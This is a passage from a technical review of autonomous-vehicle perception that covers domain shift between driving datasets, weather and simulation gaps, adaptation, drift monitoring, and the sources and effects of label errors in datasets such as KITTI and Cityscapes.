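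In driving images, the object of interest often covers a tiny part of the frame, so a vector for the whole frame mostly reflects the road, buildings and weather. Searching through enlarged sections of the image helps but takes much more computing. The models also work less well on objects that were rare in their own training data, so they will find a wheelchair more reliably than a regional type of farm vehicle that hardly anyone has photographed and captioned. For something that rare, developers may have to arrange recordings or generate synthetic images.

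Some of the examples found in the search have to be kept out of the training set for testing. A developer who trains on all 80 wheelchair users from the archive may well have closed the gap but has no examples left to test whether that happened. All frames from one encounter have to go into the same set. If the test set contains 20 encounters and the retrained detector finds the wheelchair user in every one, its miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 14%.

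## Training data that differ from what the vehicle's sensors see

A training set can contain thousands of examples of every kind of object and still teach a network the wrong relation between sensor data and labels. For example, German cars are shorter than American ones, so a detector trained only in Germany will tend to draw boxes that are too short for cars in Phoenix. Such a domain mismatch can also come from differences in season, camera, LiDAR model or LiDAR position on the vehicle, or from the use of a simulator.

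### What can change

Let $x$ be the sensor data and $y$ the correct label. The probability of seeing both together is

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

In the simplest kind of mismatch, only the inputs $p(x)$ change. Fog makes a pedestrian paler, but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

The frequency of each class, $p(y)$, can also differ between the training data and the road. A network trained where cyclists are rare will tend to favour other classes when the evidence is ambiguous, which makes it more likely to misclassify cyclists in a city like Amsterdam, where they are common. Object positions matter too. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) maps the labelled objects in four driving datasets and finds that their locations around the vehicle differ significantly between datasets.

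Finally, the right answer for the same input, $p(y\mid x)$, can change. This happens when a road marking means something else across a border, or when the new dataset uses different classes. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026) transferred LiDAR networks from the Waymo Open Dataset to nuScenes, which splits some of Waymo's classes into finer ones and adds new ones. Accuracy was consistently lower on the split and added classes than on the unchanged classes.

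### Importance weights

If only the inputs change, developers can in principle correct the training loss by multiplying each example's loss by an importance weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

The weighted average over the training data then estimates the loss on the road. If 2% of the training frames show night scenes but the vehicle will do 30% of its driving at night, each night frame gets a weight of 15 and each day frame a weight of 0.71. In a set of 10,000 frames, the 200 night frames then carry 30% of the total weight. This makes the estimate noisier, because the effective number of examples, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, falls to 2,000.

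If the training data contain no night frames, the denominator of the weight is zero and there is nothing to weight. Weighting also does harm if the correct labels are different in the new place, because it emphasizes labels that are wrong there. Nobody can calculate the probability density of a camera image with millions of pixels. In practice, developers can weight by a few recorded properties, such as light and weather, which leaves every other difference uncorrected.

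### German training data and American cars

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known case study, converted five driving datasets to one format, trained the LiDAR detector PointRCNN on each and tested it on all of them. The datasets included KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, and a sample of the Waymo data from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A car counted as found only if the volume shared by the predicted and labelled boxes was at least 70% of the total volume they covered together.

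When tested on Waymo data, the detector trained on Waymo scored an average precision (AP) of 85.3 for unobstructed cars within 30 metres, while the one trained on KITTI scored 11.9.

The low score came mainly from badly drawn boxes rather than missed cars. When Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on KITTI and lowered the required overlap below 40%, those trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

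*Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists average car sizes for the same datasets, and these sizes show why.

| Average car | KITTI | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1.62 m | 2.11 m | +30% |
| Height | 1.53 m | 1.79 m | +17% |
| Length | 3.89 m | 4.80 m | +23% |

A box of the average KITTI size, centered on an average Waymo car, fills only 53% of the car's box, so it counts as a miss despite its perfect position. A LiDAR records only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to guess part of the car's size. According to *CornerPoint3D* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2025), detectors base this guess on the average sizes in their training data. The correct size for similar laser points is different in the United States, so importance weights would not have helped much.

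Wang and colleagues tried several corrections on the detector trained on KITTI.

| Detector tested on Waymo | AP, cars within 30 m |
|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI, unchanged | 11.9 |
| Average size difference added to its output boxes | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned on KITTI scenes with enlarged cars | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuned on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| True sizes substituted for the predicted ones | 77.1 |
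| Trained on Waymo | 85.3 |

The researchers enlarged the cars in the KITTI scenes by adding the average size difference between the two datasets to each labelled box and stretching the laser points inside to match. They then continued training on the altered scenes. This recovered 56% of the performance loss without using any labelled Waymo scenes. Substituting the true car sizes recovered 89%, but this requires knowing those sizes in advance, so it only shows how much of the loss came from size.

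Adding the size difference to the detector's predicted boxes did much worse because the detector had already partly adjusted to the larger cars, so the correction overshot. But when the boxes were compared from above, the same correction raised the score from 45.2 to 86.1, so most of the remaining error must have been vertical.

The correction requires knowing the average car size in the new place. Wang and colleagues took it from the labels of the target dataset and suggested using vehicle registrations or sales figures instead, but according to *MDT3D* (2023), such label statistics are rarely available in practice. Size also explained less of the accuracy loss when a detector trained on KITTI was tested on nuScenes. The correction raised AP only from 13.3 to 23.9, compared with 38.1 for a detector trained on nuScenes.

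A badly sized box is less serious for a vehicle in traffic than a missing one, but it can still make the vehicle misjudge the gap to the car ahead. If the box's centre is right but the box is 0.9 metres too short, the gap appears 0.45 metres longer than it is. *CornerPoint3D* therefore proposes scores for how accurately a detector places the surfaces nearest to the vehicle.

### What later cross-dataset tests found

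Newer network designs did not remove the problem. In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues tested three LiDAR detectors, one of them based on a transformer, the design behind large language models. When trained on Waymo and tested on nearby cars in KITTI, the detectors scored 25.1, 25.6 and 35.3. The same designs trained on KITTI scored 91.2, 89.4 and 82.6. The detectors trained on Waymo were by far the least accurate on width, the dimension in which the two datasets differ most.

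Differences in LiDAR probably explain some losses that car size cannot. A detector trained on Waymo scored 24.5 on nuScenes, against 41.3 for one trained on nuScenes, even though the average car sizes in the two datasets differ by only 3 to 8%. The nuScenes LiDAR has 32 beams, and Wang and colleagues counted about ten times as many laser points per car in Waymo as in nuScenes. *AutoExpert* (2025) also reports severe losses for a detector moved from the Argoverse 2 dataset to nuScenes and attributes them to the datasets' different LiDARs.

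Abrecht and colleagues note that a careful mix of sensors and mounting positions can make training data more varied, but studies conflict on whether training on several datasets at once improves performance. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, quote scores from MDT3D in which a multi-dataset detector did worse than specialised ones on all four datasets, with a fall from 40.2 to 6.4 on Waymo. But *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistent gains from joint training on five datasets. Its network also predicts the position of each camera, and each dataset trains only the outputs for which it has labels. Pooling data probably helps if the network can account for differences between sensors and labelling rules, and hurts if it has to average over them.

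### The same streets with different sensors

Public datasets differ in country, sensors and labelling rules at once, so comparisons between them rarely isolate a cause. Tanaka and colleagues, at the Japanese company TIER IV, came closer by applying the same labelling rules to recordings made in Japan with a robotaxi and a bus. The robotaxi has its main LiDAR on the roof, while the bus has LiDARs at the front, rear and front corners.

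On test data from the bus, a detector trained on the bus data scored an mAP of 62.0, while one trained on the taxi data scored 53.1. The taxi-trained detector scored only 36.4 at detecting buses, against 86.6 for a detector trained on both vehicles' data. On pedestrians it scored 65.0, slightly above the jointly trained detector's 63.9. Sensor position may not be the whole reason for the weakness on buses. The taxi data may have contained too few good examples of them, since the taxi-trained detector scored only 49.7 on buses in the taxi's own test data, and adding the bus recordings to the training data raised that score to 66.4.

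Camera-based perception is more sensitive than LiDAR-based perception to a change in sensor position between training and use. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares sensors on vehicles with sensors on roadside infrastructure and attributes the difference to the 3D structure that a point cloud keeps when the sensor moves or turns. A single camera image does not record distance, so the network has to infer it from cues that depend on the camera.

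Apparent size is one cue to distance that depends on the camera. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ is $fH/Z$ pixels tall in the image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. In training images taken with $f=1{,}200$, a car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away is 60 pixels tall. A camera with $f=900$ shows the same car 45 pixels tall, which corresponded to a distance of 40 metres in the training data. Mounting height has a similar effect. If developers lower a camera from 2 metres to 1.5, the point where a car 30 metres away touches a flat road moves to the image row that previously corresponded to 40 metres.

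In *CoIn3D*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor results of camera-based detectors moved to unfamiliar vehicles to differences in the lens, mounting, number and layout of the cameras. Their method divides the network's features by the square of the focal length, adds the distance to the ground at each pixel as an input, and trains on rendered views from many randomly chosen cameras. They report significant gains for three types of detector when training on one of the nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft datasets and testing on another.

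### Fog, rain, snow and night

According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), bad weather lowers the contrast of camera images and adds noise to them, and it makes LiDAR point clouds sparse and unstable because particles in the air scatter the light. Radar is less affected but gives only a coarse outline of objects.

To measure how this mismatch affects camera-based detection, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them, without adaptation, on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. The largest loss occurred at night and was 62.9% of the clear-weather mean average precision (mAP). Averaged over the four conditions, even the least robust detector, DETR, kept 69% of its clear-weather score.

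The test images also come from different places and cameras, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of weather. A test on clear daytime images from the second dataset would have separated the effect of weather from that of place and camera. The night set also contains 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and those 22 trucks determine a quarter of the night mAP. The finding that bad weather reduces bus detection most is tentative because the fog set contains only 23 buses.

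*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the sun's height affected detection more than any other weather setting. But in one case, in clear conditions at 30 miles per hour, an object was detected late because something partly hid it, which led to a potentially unsafe situation.

A developer who cannot retrain a detector for fog can lower its detection threshold in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover missed objects for a stated increase in false alarms. A lower threshold can recover only objects to which the detector still assigns some score. Setting the thresholds also requires real bad-weather images, which are scarce. The Foggy Driving test set, for example, has 101.

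### Simulated and generated data

Because real fog is hard to record on demand, researchers add it to clear images. The usual formula mixes the true colour $J$ of each pixel with the colour $A$ of the fog, according to the distance $d$:

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

With $\beta=0.03$ per metre, or a visibility of about 100 metres, an object keeps 47% of its contrast at 25 metres, 22% at 50 and 5% at 100. The labels stay valid because nothing in the scene has moved. Foggy Cityscapes uses a version of this formula that assumes fog of equal density everywhere. Real fog is patchy, glows around headlights and leaves drops on the lens, and images made with the formula don't expose a network to these effects during training.

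A simulator builds the whole scene. It can put a child behind a parked car a thousand times, at no risk to anyone, and it produces exact labels, including the distance of every pixel. The gap between simulated and real data has several sources:

- Surfaces and lighting are too clean or too uniform.
- The simulated camera or LiDAR lacks the noise, glare and missing returns of a real one.
- Streets contain a few dozen models of cars and people, arranged by rules.
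- The labels are too good. A simulator can label a pedestrian whom fog hides completely, and training on that label rewards guessing.

Generative networks, which learn to produce driving images or video from recordings, narrow the gap in appearance, but their images may not match the labels. For example, a developer may use the requested position of a cyclist as the label when the network has drawn the cyclist a metre to the left or not at all. Like vision-language models, these networks are also likely to do worst on rare objects, which are often the ones developers want.

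A network trained partly on synthetic images can learn to tell them from real ones. If all the wheelchair users in the training data come from a simulator and all the other pedestrians from real streets, the network can recognise wheelchair users by their unnaturally smooth surfaces. It will then do well on simulated test images and fail on the road. Adding simulated images of other pedestrians and at least some real images of wheelchair users makes this cue less useful.

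Whether synthetic data helps also depends on what it is compared with. An experiment that keeps the total number of images constant and raises the synthetic share from 0 to 100% measures how well synthetic images replace real ones. But most developers want to know what they gain by adding synthetic images to all the real ones they have. Measuring this requires keeping the real set fixed and adding, for example, the same number of synthetic images, then ten times as many. A control network should train for equally long on the real images alone, because longer training can itself raise the score. All versions have to be tested on real images, with separate results for the rare cases that the synthetic data was meant to cover.

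The enlarged KITTI cars and the camera views that Kuang and colleagues render are both partly synthetic, and the methods that use them improved transfer considerably. Both methods start from real recordings and change only the property known to differ, so they are less likely to introduce a new mismatch. Kuang and colleagues use the rendered views only in training and run the trained detector on real images, so their gains cannot come from rendering flaws that training and test data share.

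### Adapting a network to a new domain

Domain adaptation adjusts a trained network to a new domain, usually with unlabelled recordings from it. One family of methods trains the network to produce features from which a second network cannot identify an image's domain. If the domains contain object types in different proportions, matching the features may require the network to confuse, say, trucks with buses. *MDT3D* notes that these methods have had less success with LiDAR because the sensors differ so much.

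Another family of methods uses self-training. The network labels the new recordings itself, keeps its high-confidence predictions (pseudo-labels) and trains on them, often for several rounds. If its high-confidence bounding boxes are too wide, training on them reinforces that error.

Zhang and colleagues examined one such method, ST3D, in the move from Waymo to KITTI. Randomly varying the size of cars during training on Waymo raised AP on KITTI from 25.1 to 46.6 before the network had processed any KITTI data. Self-training then brought AP to between 50.9 and 67.3, depending on when the researchers stopped it. When they used a random quarter of the KITTI recordings, AP ranged from 27.9 to 66.2. Choosing the best stopping point requires KITTI labels, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The adapted detectors also got worse on Waymo, so a developer who wants good detection in both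 settings needs two networks or further training on both datasets.

On the Japanese bus, self-training with pseudo-labels lowered the taxi-trained detector's mAP from 53.1 to 52.0 and its pedestrian score from 65.0 to 58.6. Using true labels for 10% of the bus data, at most about 1,300 frames, raised mAP to 61.8, almost the level of the detector trained on all the bus data. This result and the one from the ten labelled Waymo scenes suggest that labelling a small sample from the new domain is usually a better use of effort than an elaborate method that avoids labels. The sample also lets the developer measure whether the adaptation worked.

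### Change after deployment

Training data that match a vehicle's surroundings at release may not match them a year later. Abrecht and colleagues point out that such changes happen on very different time scales: weather changes with the seasons, sensors age, and fashion and technology bring new clothes and new kinds of vehicle. Developers can record seasonal changes in advance because they are predictable, but they could not have recorded electric scooters before those existed.

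Drift monitoring compares data from vehicles in service with reference data from the time of release. The simplest monitors track properties of the input, such as image brightness or the number of laser points per sweep. Others track the network's feature vectors or its outputs, such as the number of pedestrians detected per kilometre and the average confidence score. When a value leaves its normal range, engineers inspect recordings, have a sample labelled and decide whether to clean a sensor, recalibrate it or retrain the network.

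Whether an alarm detects a slow change in sensor data depends on which earlier data the current data are compared with. Suppose a LiDAR loses 0.5% of its remaining points each month and the alarm is set at a loss of 5%. The alarm goes off in the eleventh month if the data are compared with those from the release date, but never if they are compared with the previous month's.

Rare new types of object also barely change an average. If one object in 2,000 is now a scooter rider and the detector's confidence for riders is 0.5 instead of the usual 0.9, average confidence falls by only 0.0002. Making the monitors more sensitive produces false alarms. If each of 200 statistics has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, there will be two a day on average. Many real changes are also harmless, such as fewer children near schools during the holidays.

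A detector's confidence is a weak signal that its inputs differ from the training data because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, its calibration gets worse on such inputs. A detector that confidently treats a new kind of vehicle as background produces no unusual output. If a city changes the meaning of a lane marking, the images look almost the same and the outputs don't change, although they are now wrong. Only new labels made under the new rules would show the error. Developers therefore need to keep labelling a random sample of recordings from vehicles in service, even when no monitor raises an alert.

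Test-time adaptation adjusts the network while it is in use, for example by making its predictions consistent across altered versions of the same input. This could help with a sudden change of weather. But consistent predictions can still be wrong, and a network that has adapted to a long tunnel may perform worse when the vehicle leaves it. The vehicle would also be driving with untested parameters.

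## Where label errors come from and how common they are

People and software make errors in a noticeable share of the labels that developers use as ground truth to train and test perception networks. They overlook objects, put boxes in the wrong place and choose the wrong class. How common these errors are depends heavily on how one defines which objects should have a label. In KITTI, the driving dataset from Karlsruhe, the number of missing objects ranges from 1% to 57% of the number of original labels, depending on that definition.

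### Three kinds of error

To count label errors, researchers compare the old labels with new and more careful ones. They measure how well two boxes $A$ and $B$ agree by their intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four public datasets and sorted the differences as follows.

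| Error | Definition | Typical origin |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | No old box overlaps the new one with an IoU above 0.1 | Small, hidden or crowded objects; rules that exclude them |
| Misplaced box | An old box overlaps the new one with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Hidden edges; poor timing or calibration |
| Wrong class | The boxes have an IoU above 0.7 but different classes | Similar classes; vague definitions |

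These limits are lenient. Two boxes of equal size, offset sideways by a third of their width, have an IoU of 0.5, so a box around a pedestrian 30 pixels wide can be 10 pixels too far to one side before it counts as misplaced.

Missing objects are the hardest errors to avoid, because an annotator can check an existing box at a glance but has to search the whole image for a missing one. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had annotators look for people in KITTI images in two ways. When three annotators drew boxes directly around anyone not yet marked, they produced 2,833 boxes. When annotators first put points on people and then drew boxes around the points, they produced 2,099. The combined set, without duplicates, had 3,078 boxes. Some of these did not contain a pedestrian, and a later step sorted those out. Still, neither method found everyone,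 although finding people was the annotators' only task. The researchers concluded that at least 18% of pedestrian labels in the original data were missing or inaccurate.

### Re-annotating KITTI

For the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues extended the work to seven KITTI classes. They divided the labelling into small tasks for paid annotators in India:

1. Three annotators in turn search each image for one class at a time, such as cyclists, and put a point on every example that doesn't have one. Their instructions tell them to include doubtful cases.
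2. One annotator draws a tight box around the object at each point, and a second checks or corrects it.
3. At least 11 annotators choose the object's class or answer that they can't tell. Their answers form a soft label, which gives a probability for each class. If nine choose "pedestrian" and two choose "cyclist", the soft label is 82% pedestrian and 18% cyclist.
4. Further annotators judge the ambiguous objects, and experts remove duplicate boxes.

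At the average times the researchers report, this comes to roughly 1,000 hours for KITTI's 7,481 images, or about eight minutes per image.

The original KITTI labels covered 39,597 objects and the new ones cover 63,348, counting only those for which one class had a probability above 50%. Labelled pedestrians increased from 4,487 to 7,381, and seated people from 222 to 1,030. Experts then searched 600 random images for visible objects without a box. The original labels had a false negative rate of 41.5%, compared with 11.6% for the new ones. Only one expert reviewed each image and may have missed objects, so both rates could be somewhat too low.

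However, KITTI's creators had left most of the added objects unlabelled deliberately, not by mistake. They had marked some regions of the images "don't care", and these regions contained 71% of the 22,710 missing objects. Many of the others were very small. The table shows the count under narrower definitions, both as a number and as a percentage of the 39,597 original labels.

| Missing objects in KITTI | Whole image | Outside "don't care" regions |
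|---|---|---|
| Any height, class probability at least 50% | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| At least 25 pixels tall, at least 50% | 4,530 (11.4%) | 1,865 (4.7%) |
| At least 40 pixels tall, at least 50% | 1,179 (3.0%) | 545 (1.4%) |
| At least 40 pixels tall, at least 80% | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

The last row uses the stricter definition from Penquitt and colleagues, and its 2.4% still includes the "don't care" regions. The true miss rate for large objects must be higher than 2.4%, because the original labels in the denominator include many labels for small objects.

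The stricter definition excludes some children who are so close that a car would already have to brake. With a focal length of 720 pixels, close to that of KITTI's cameras, a child one metre tall is less than 40 pixels high beyond 18 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop if its brakes respond after half a second.

A "don't care" region does no harm if the developer leaves it out of both training and scoring. If the training software ignores the marking, the network learns to treat every car and pedestrian in the region as background.

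### Cityscapes and the limits of the comparison

Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street images, changed much less. The number of labelled objects rose by 5.1%, from 62,649 to 65,856, and the false negative rate fell from 11.1% to 3.8%. Missing objects amounted to 8.4% of the original labels under the broad definition and 3.6% under the stricter one. By the stricter measure, Cityscapes was missing more than KITTI, despite its reputation for careful labelling. Part of this difference arises because the original annotators sometimes put one label on a whole row of parked bicycles, and Penquitt and colleagues left such group labels out of the comparison. The number of labelled bicycles in the validation set rose from 1,175 to 1,872.

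The number of errors found also depended on how the annotators worked. In the Cityscapes training set, they saw the original boxes and only added missing objects, while they labelled the validation set from scratch. Misplaced boxes made up 2.2% of the original labels in the training set and 12.3% in the validation set. The two sets probably do not differ that much in quality, so a review that begins with the existing labels seems to leave most of their errors uncorrected.

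Wrong classes were rare in both datasets. An expert checked 200 original labels from each and found five that were certainly wrong in KITTI and three in Cityscapes. Wrong classes were no less common in the new labels.

In KITTI, 849 of the original boxes had no counterpart in the new labels. Experts judged that 594 of them showed real objects that the new labels had missed and that belonged in the dataset. They rejected the other 255 as boxes around nothing or around something that should not have a label. Such boxes therefore seem to be much less common in KITTI than missing boxes.

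KITTI also had no explicit labelling policy, so the researchers wrote their own after studying the original labels. Some of the "errors" are therefore differences between two sets of rules, neither of which is necessarily wrong.

### How instructions get lost between companies

Annotators need rules even for a familiar class such as "pedestrian", because it is not obvious whether it includes someone sitting at a bus stop, pushing a bicycle or riding a scooter. In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators were more focused and gave less ambiguous answers when two simpler questions replaced "Is the object a pedestrian?". They first decided whether the object was a real human, and then whether the person was standing or walking, riding, sitting or doing something else.

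In the car industry, the people who write labelling rules often work for a different company from the people who apply them. Saeeda and colleagues studied this division of work through 19 interviews, held between October 2024 and April 2025, with specialists from six companies and four research institutes. The companies included a carmaker, its suppliers and an annotation firm. The researchers coded about 1,050 passages from the transcripts and identified 18 types of error, which they grouped under three dimensions of data quality.

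| Dimension | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; omissions linked to privacy rules; missing edge cases; selection bias; poor synchronisation or calibration |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; faulty boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators unaware of the purpose; poor hand-offs; little review or logging; no common standards; labels misaligned between sensors |

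Most of these items are working conditions that lead to label errors, and only some are label errors in the narrow sense. The interviewees mentioned the working conditions most often. Insufficient guidance was the most frequent item under accuracy, ambiguous instructions under consistency, and selection bias and the lack of a feedback loop under completeness.

Instructions change between the carmaker and the annotators, partly because the annotation firm may never see the original requirements. One interviewee described teams that labelled data themselves and settled difficult cases in meetings without writing the decisions down. Communication in the other direction, including questions and corrections, is also poor. Without feedback, an annotator who has misunderstood a rule repeats the mistake in every batch. Some annotators told another interviewee that they could do better work if they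 knew what the labels were for.

Suppose a carmaker wants the box around a cyclist to include a child trailer, but the supplier's summary says only "rider and bicycle". One annotation firm includes trailers because its staff asked about them, and another leaves them out. If each firm measures agreement among its own annotators, both will score well. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two firms' labels for the same scene, and by then a network may have been trained on both.

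Quality targets can also hide label errors. One interviewee mentioned annotation companies that aimed for 95% accuracy and relied on manual review. If accuracy means the share of drawn boxes that are correct, an annotator who draws 800 perfect boxes and overlooks 200 pedestrians scores 100%. A contract therefore needs a separate limit for missed objects, preferably one for each object class and distance range.

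The interviews are good evidence of how errors arise but not of how common they are. Saeeda and colleagues did not inspect any labels, and an error that many specialists remember may be rare in the data. The researchers also dropped from their list every error type that came up three times or fewer, such as skipped frames. Four practitioners, all from the European car industry, later judged the list useful. One of the researchers works at Kognic, which sells annotation services.

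### Accepting a suggested answer

Annotators often start from a suggestion, because confirming an answer is faster than finding one. In the third step of the re-annotation, the annotators saw the class for which somebody had placed the point, which can bias them towards agreeing. Penquitt and colleagues measured the effect by having 11 annotators classify 1,000 objects from each dataset again without a suggestion, which took about twice as long. For COCO's everyday photographs, they repeated the test for each group of classes.

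| Objects | Average probability of the suggested class, with suggestion | Without suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Cityscapes | 88.8% | 82.7% |
| COCO, vehicles | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 90.2% | 73.4% |

The bias was strong for kitchen objects, modest for Cityscapes and absent for KITTI. It probably matters most when classes are hard to tell apart, as with a cup and a small bowl. This is mildly reassuring about the labels for common road users, but mobility scooters and unusual delivery vehicles may be closer to the kitchen objects in how hard they are to classify.

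The test also covered only the choice of class. A suggestion can mislead an annotator about the position of a box too, because annotators tend to approve a box that looks roughly right. Annotators saw the old boxes when they worked on the Cityscapes training set, and the low rate of misplaced boxes there is consistent with this.

### Boxes fitted to the wrong moment

An annotator can follow the instructions exactly and still put a box in the wrong place. A rotating LiDAR typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, but the label should give each object's position at a single reference time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during the sweep. If the laser hits it 30 milliseconds after the reference time and the annotator fits the box to the laser points, the box is 0.9 metres too far forward. The same delay causes an error of 0.4 metres for a car at 50 km/h and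 less than 5 centimetres for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second.

*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one. The errors are easiest to see in data from vehicles with several LiDARs. Two sensors scan a passing car at different times, so its outline appears twice in the point cloud, and the annotator can fit the box to only one outline.

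If a car drives straight at a constant velocity $v$, correcting a laser point is simple. A point measured at position $p$, a time $\Delta t$ after the reference time, belongs at

$$\tilde p=p-v\,\Delta t$$

The difficulty is that nobody knows the car's exact velocity. The researchers therefore estimate it together with the position of the box, using all the labels of the same object over the recording. For each label, their method searches for a position, heading, speed, acceleration and turning rate that meet three conditions as well as possible:

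- The object moves from one box to the next in a physically plausible way.
- Most of the corrected laser points lie inside the box and close to one of its sides.
- If several positions fit, the box is the one slightly further from the recording vehicle, because the sensors see only the near side of an object.

The search starts from the original box and leaves its size unchanged.

The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected ones. Among objects moving at 3 metres per second or more, three standard deviations of the error in Argoverse 2 came to 1.36 metres along the direction of travel and 0.55 metres across it. In MAN TruckScenes, the figures were 2.54 and 1.19 metres. The errors grew with the object's speed but not with its distance from the recording vehicle. Poor calibration would instead cause errors that grow with distance and affect stationary objects too. A sensor pointing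 half a degree away from its assumed direction misplaces an object by 0.4 metres at a distance of 50 metres and by 0.9 metres at 100.

Timing does not seem to explain all the errors, though. In MAN TruckScenes, the laser points lie within 50 milliseconds of the reference time, so even a car at 30 metres per second should be misplaced by at most 1.5 metres. Errors larger than that, and many of the sideways ones, must come from ordinary inaccuracy in the labels or from the correction itself. Justo Miro and colleagues did not check the corrected boxes against independently measured positions. They report that the corrected boxes contain 18 to 30% more of the corrected laser points than the original boxes do, but the method is designed to increase that number.

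They also examined only ten recordings from each dataset, because correcting a whole dataset would take too much computing time. For Argoverse 2 they chose the ten with the fastest traffic, so the average error in the full dataset is probably smaller. Most other public datasets do not give the time of each laser point, so it is very hard to tell whether they have the same problem.

To estimate the effect on benchmark scores, the researchers randomly moved the boxes in the Argoverse 2 validation set by distances similar to the errors they had found, then scored an existing detector, VoxelNeXt, against the moved boxes. Its average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0. VoxelNeXt had beaten the previous best detector by only 2.3 points, so label errors of this size could obscure a typical advance.

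This experiment tested only the effect of making labels worse. Its random shifts also differ from real timing errors, which tend to go in one direction within a dataset. Boxes were mostly too far forward in Argoverse 2 and mostly too far back in the other two datasets. A detector trained on boxes that are consistently too far forward may learn to place its own boxes too far forward. It would then score well on test labels with the same shift while misplacing fast cars.

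### Labels made by software

An automatic labeller, such as the one Waymo used to train its STELLAR networks, runs after the drive, so it can be much larger than the network in the vehicle, spend longer on each frame and use frames from later in the recording. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the labeller can trace her back to earlier frames and label her where only a shoulder was visible.

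Tracking objects through time also spreads errors. If the labeller mistakes a mobility scooter for a motorcycle and tracks it for eight seconds at ten frames per second, it produces 80 wrong labels. A check for sudden changes of class will not find them, because all 80 give the same class.

An automatic labeller learns from a smaller set of human labels and can pick up their systematic errors. If annotators skipped people half hidden by parked cars, the labeller is likely to skip them too, but in millions of frames instead of thousands. If the human boxes were too far forward on fast cars, the automatic ones probably will be as well. A labeller trained in one country may also draw boxes of the wrong size in another, just as a detector does. The vehicle's network then learns from these labels and tends to repeat their errors.

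Human annotators also make systematic mistakes, but their mistakes differ. One may leave out distant cyclists that another includes, and the disagreement shows that there is an error. Running the same automatic labeller twice usually gives the same labels, so a second run rarely exposes its mistakes. Comparing two different automatic labellers helps only to the extent that they were not trained on the same faulty labels.

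A labeller's overall score, like a detector's, hides its errors on rare objects. If a dataset has a million pedestrians, 1,000 of them in wheelchairs, a labeller that misses 40% of the wheelchair users and 3% of everyone else has an overall miss rate of only 3.04%, but it leaves 400 wheelchair users unlabelled.

Raising the confidence threshold for automatic labels also removes labels from real objects that are small, hidden or unusual. Unless the developer excludes those areas from training, they count as background.

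Developers can have people review the automatic labels, but reviewers are better at deleting a wrong box than at noticing a missing one. Suppose a set of scenes contains 1,000 objects, and the software finds 900 of them and adds 50 false boxes. If reviewers remove 90% of the false boxes but find only 30% of the missing objects, 5 false boxes and 70 missing objects remain. Reviewers may also approve the automatic labels without checking them, but Saeeda and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels get through this way.

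If the same labeller produces both the training and the test labels, a detector scores well for repeating the labeller's mistakes. When it finds a pedestrian the labeller missed, that detection counts as a false alarm. At least part of the test set therefore needs labels from people who have not seen the software's suggestions.

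## What label errors do to a trained detector

A detector learns from wrong labels the same way it learns from right ones. If annotators overlook pedestrians at random, the detector usually still finds most pedestrians but gives them lower confidence scores. If annotators keep overlooking the same kind of pedestrian, such as people half hidden by parked cars, the detector learns to miss that kind too, and adding more labels with the same gap doesn't help.

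### How an unlabelled object lowers the score of similar ones

During training, a detector gives each of many regions in an image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an object. The target is 1 for regions that overlap a labelled box well enough and 0 for all others. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) points out that the standard loss therefore treats a region without a box as background, even if it contains a pedestrian whom the annotator overlooked. Training on that region lowers the pedestrian's score. It also lowers the scores of people who look similar, because the same parameters process them all.

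Suppose that a group of real objects look the same to the network and that annotators left a share $m$ of them unlabelled. If the network gives all of them the score $s$, the average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(s)=-(1-m)\log s-m\log(1-s)$$

The labelled objects push the score up and the unlabelled ones push it down. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{1-m}{s}+\frac{m}{1-s}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=1-m$$

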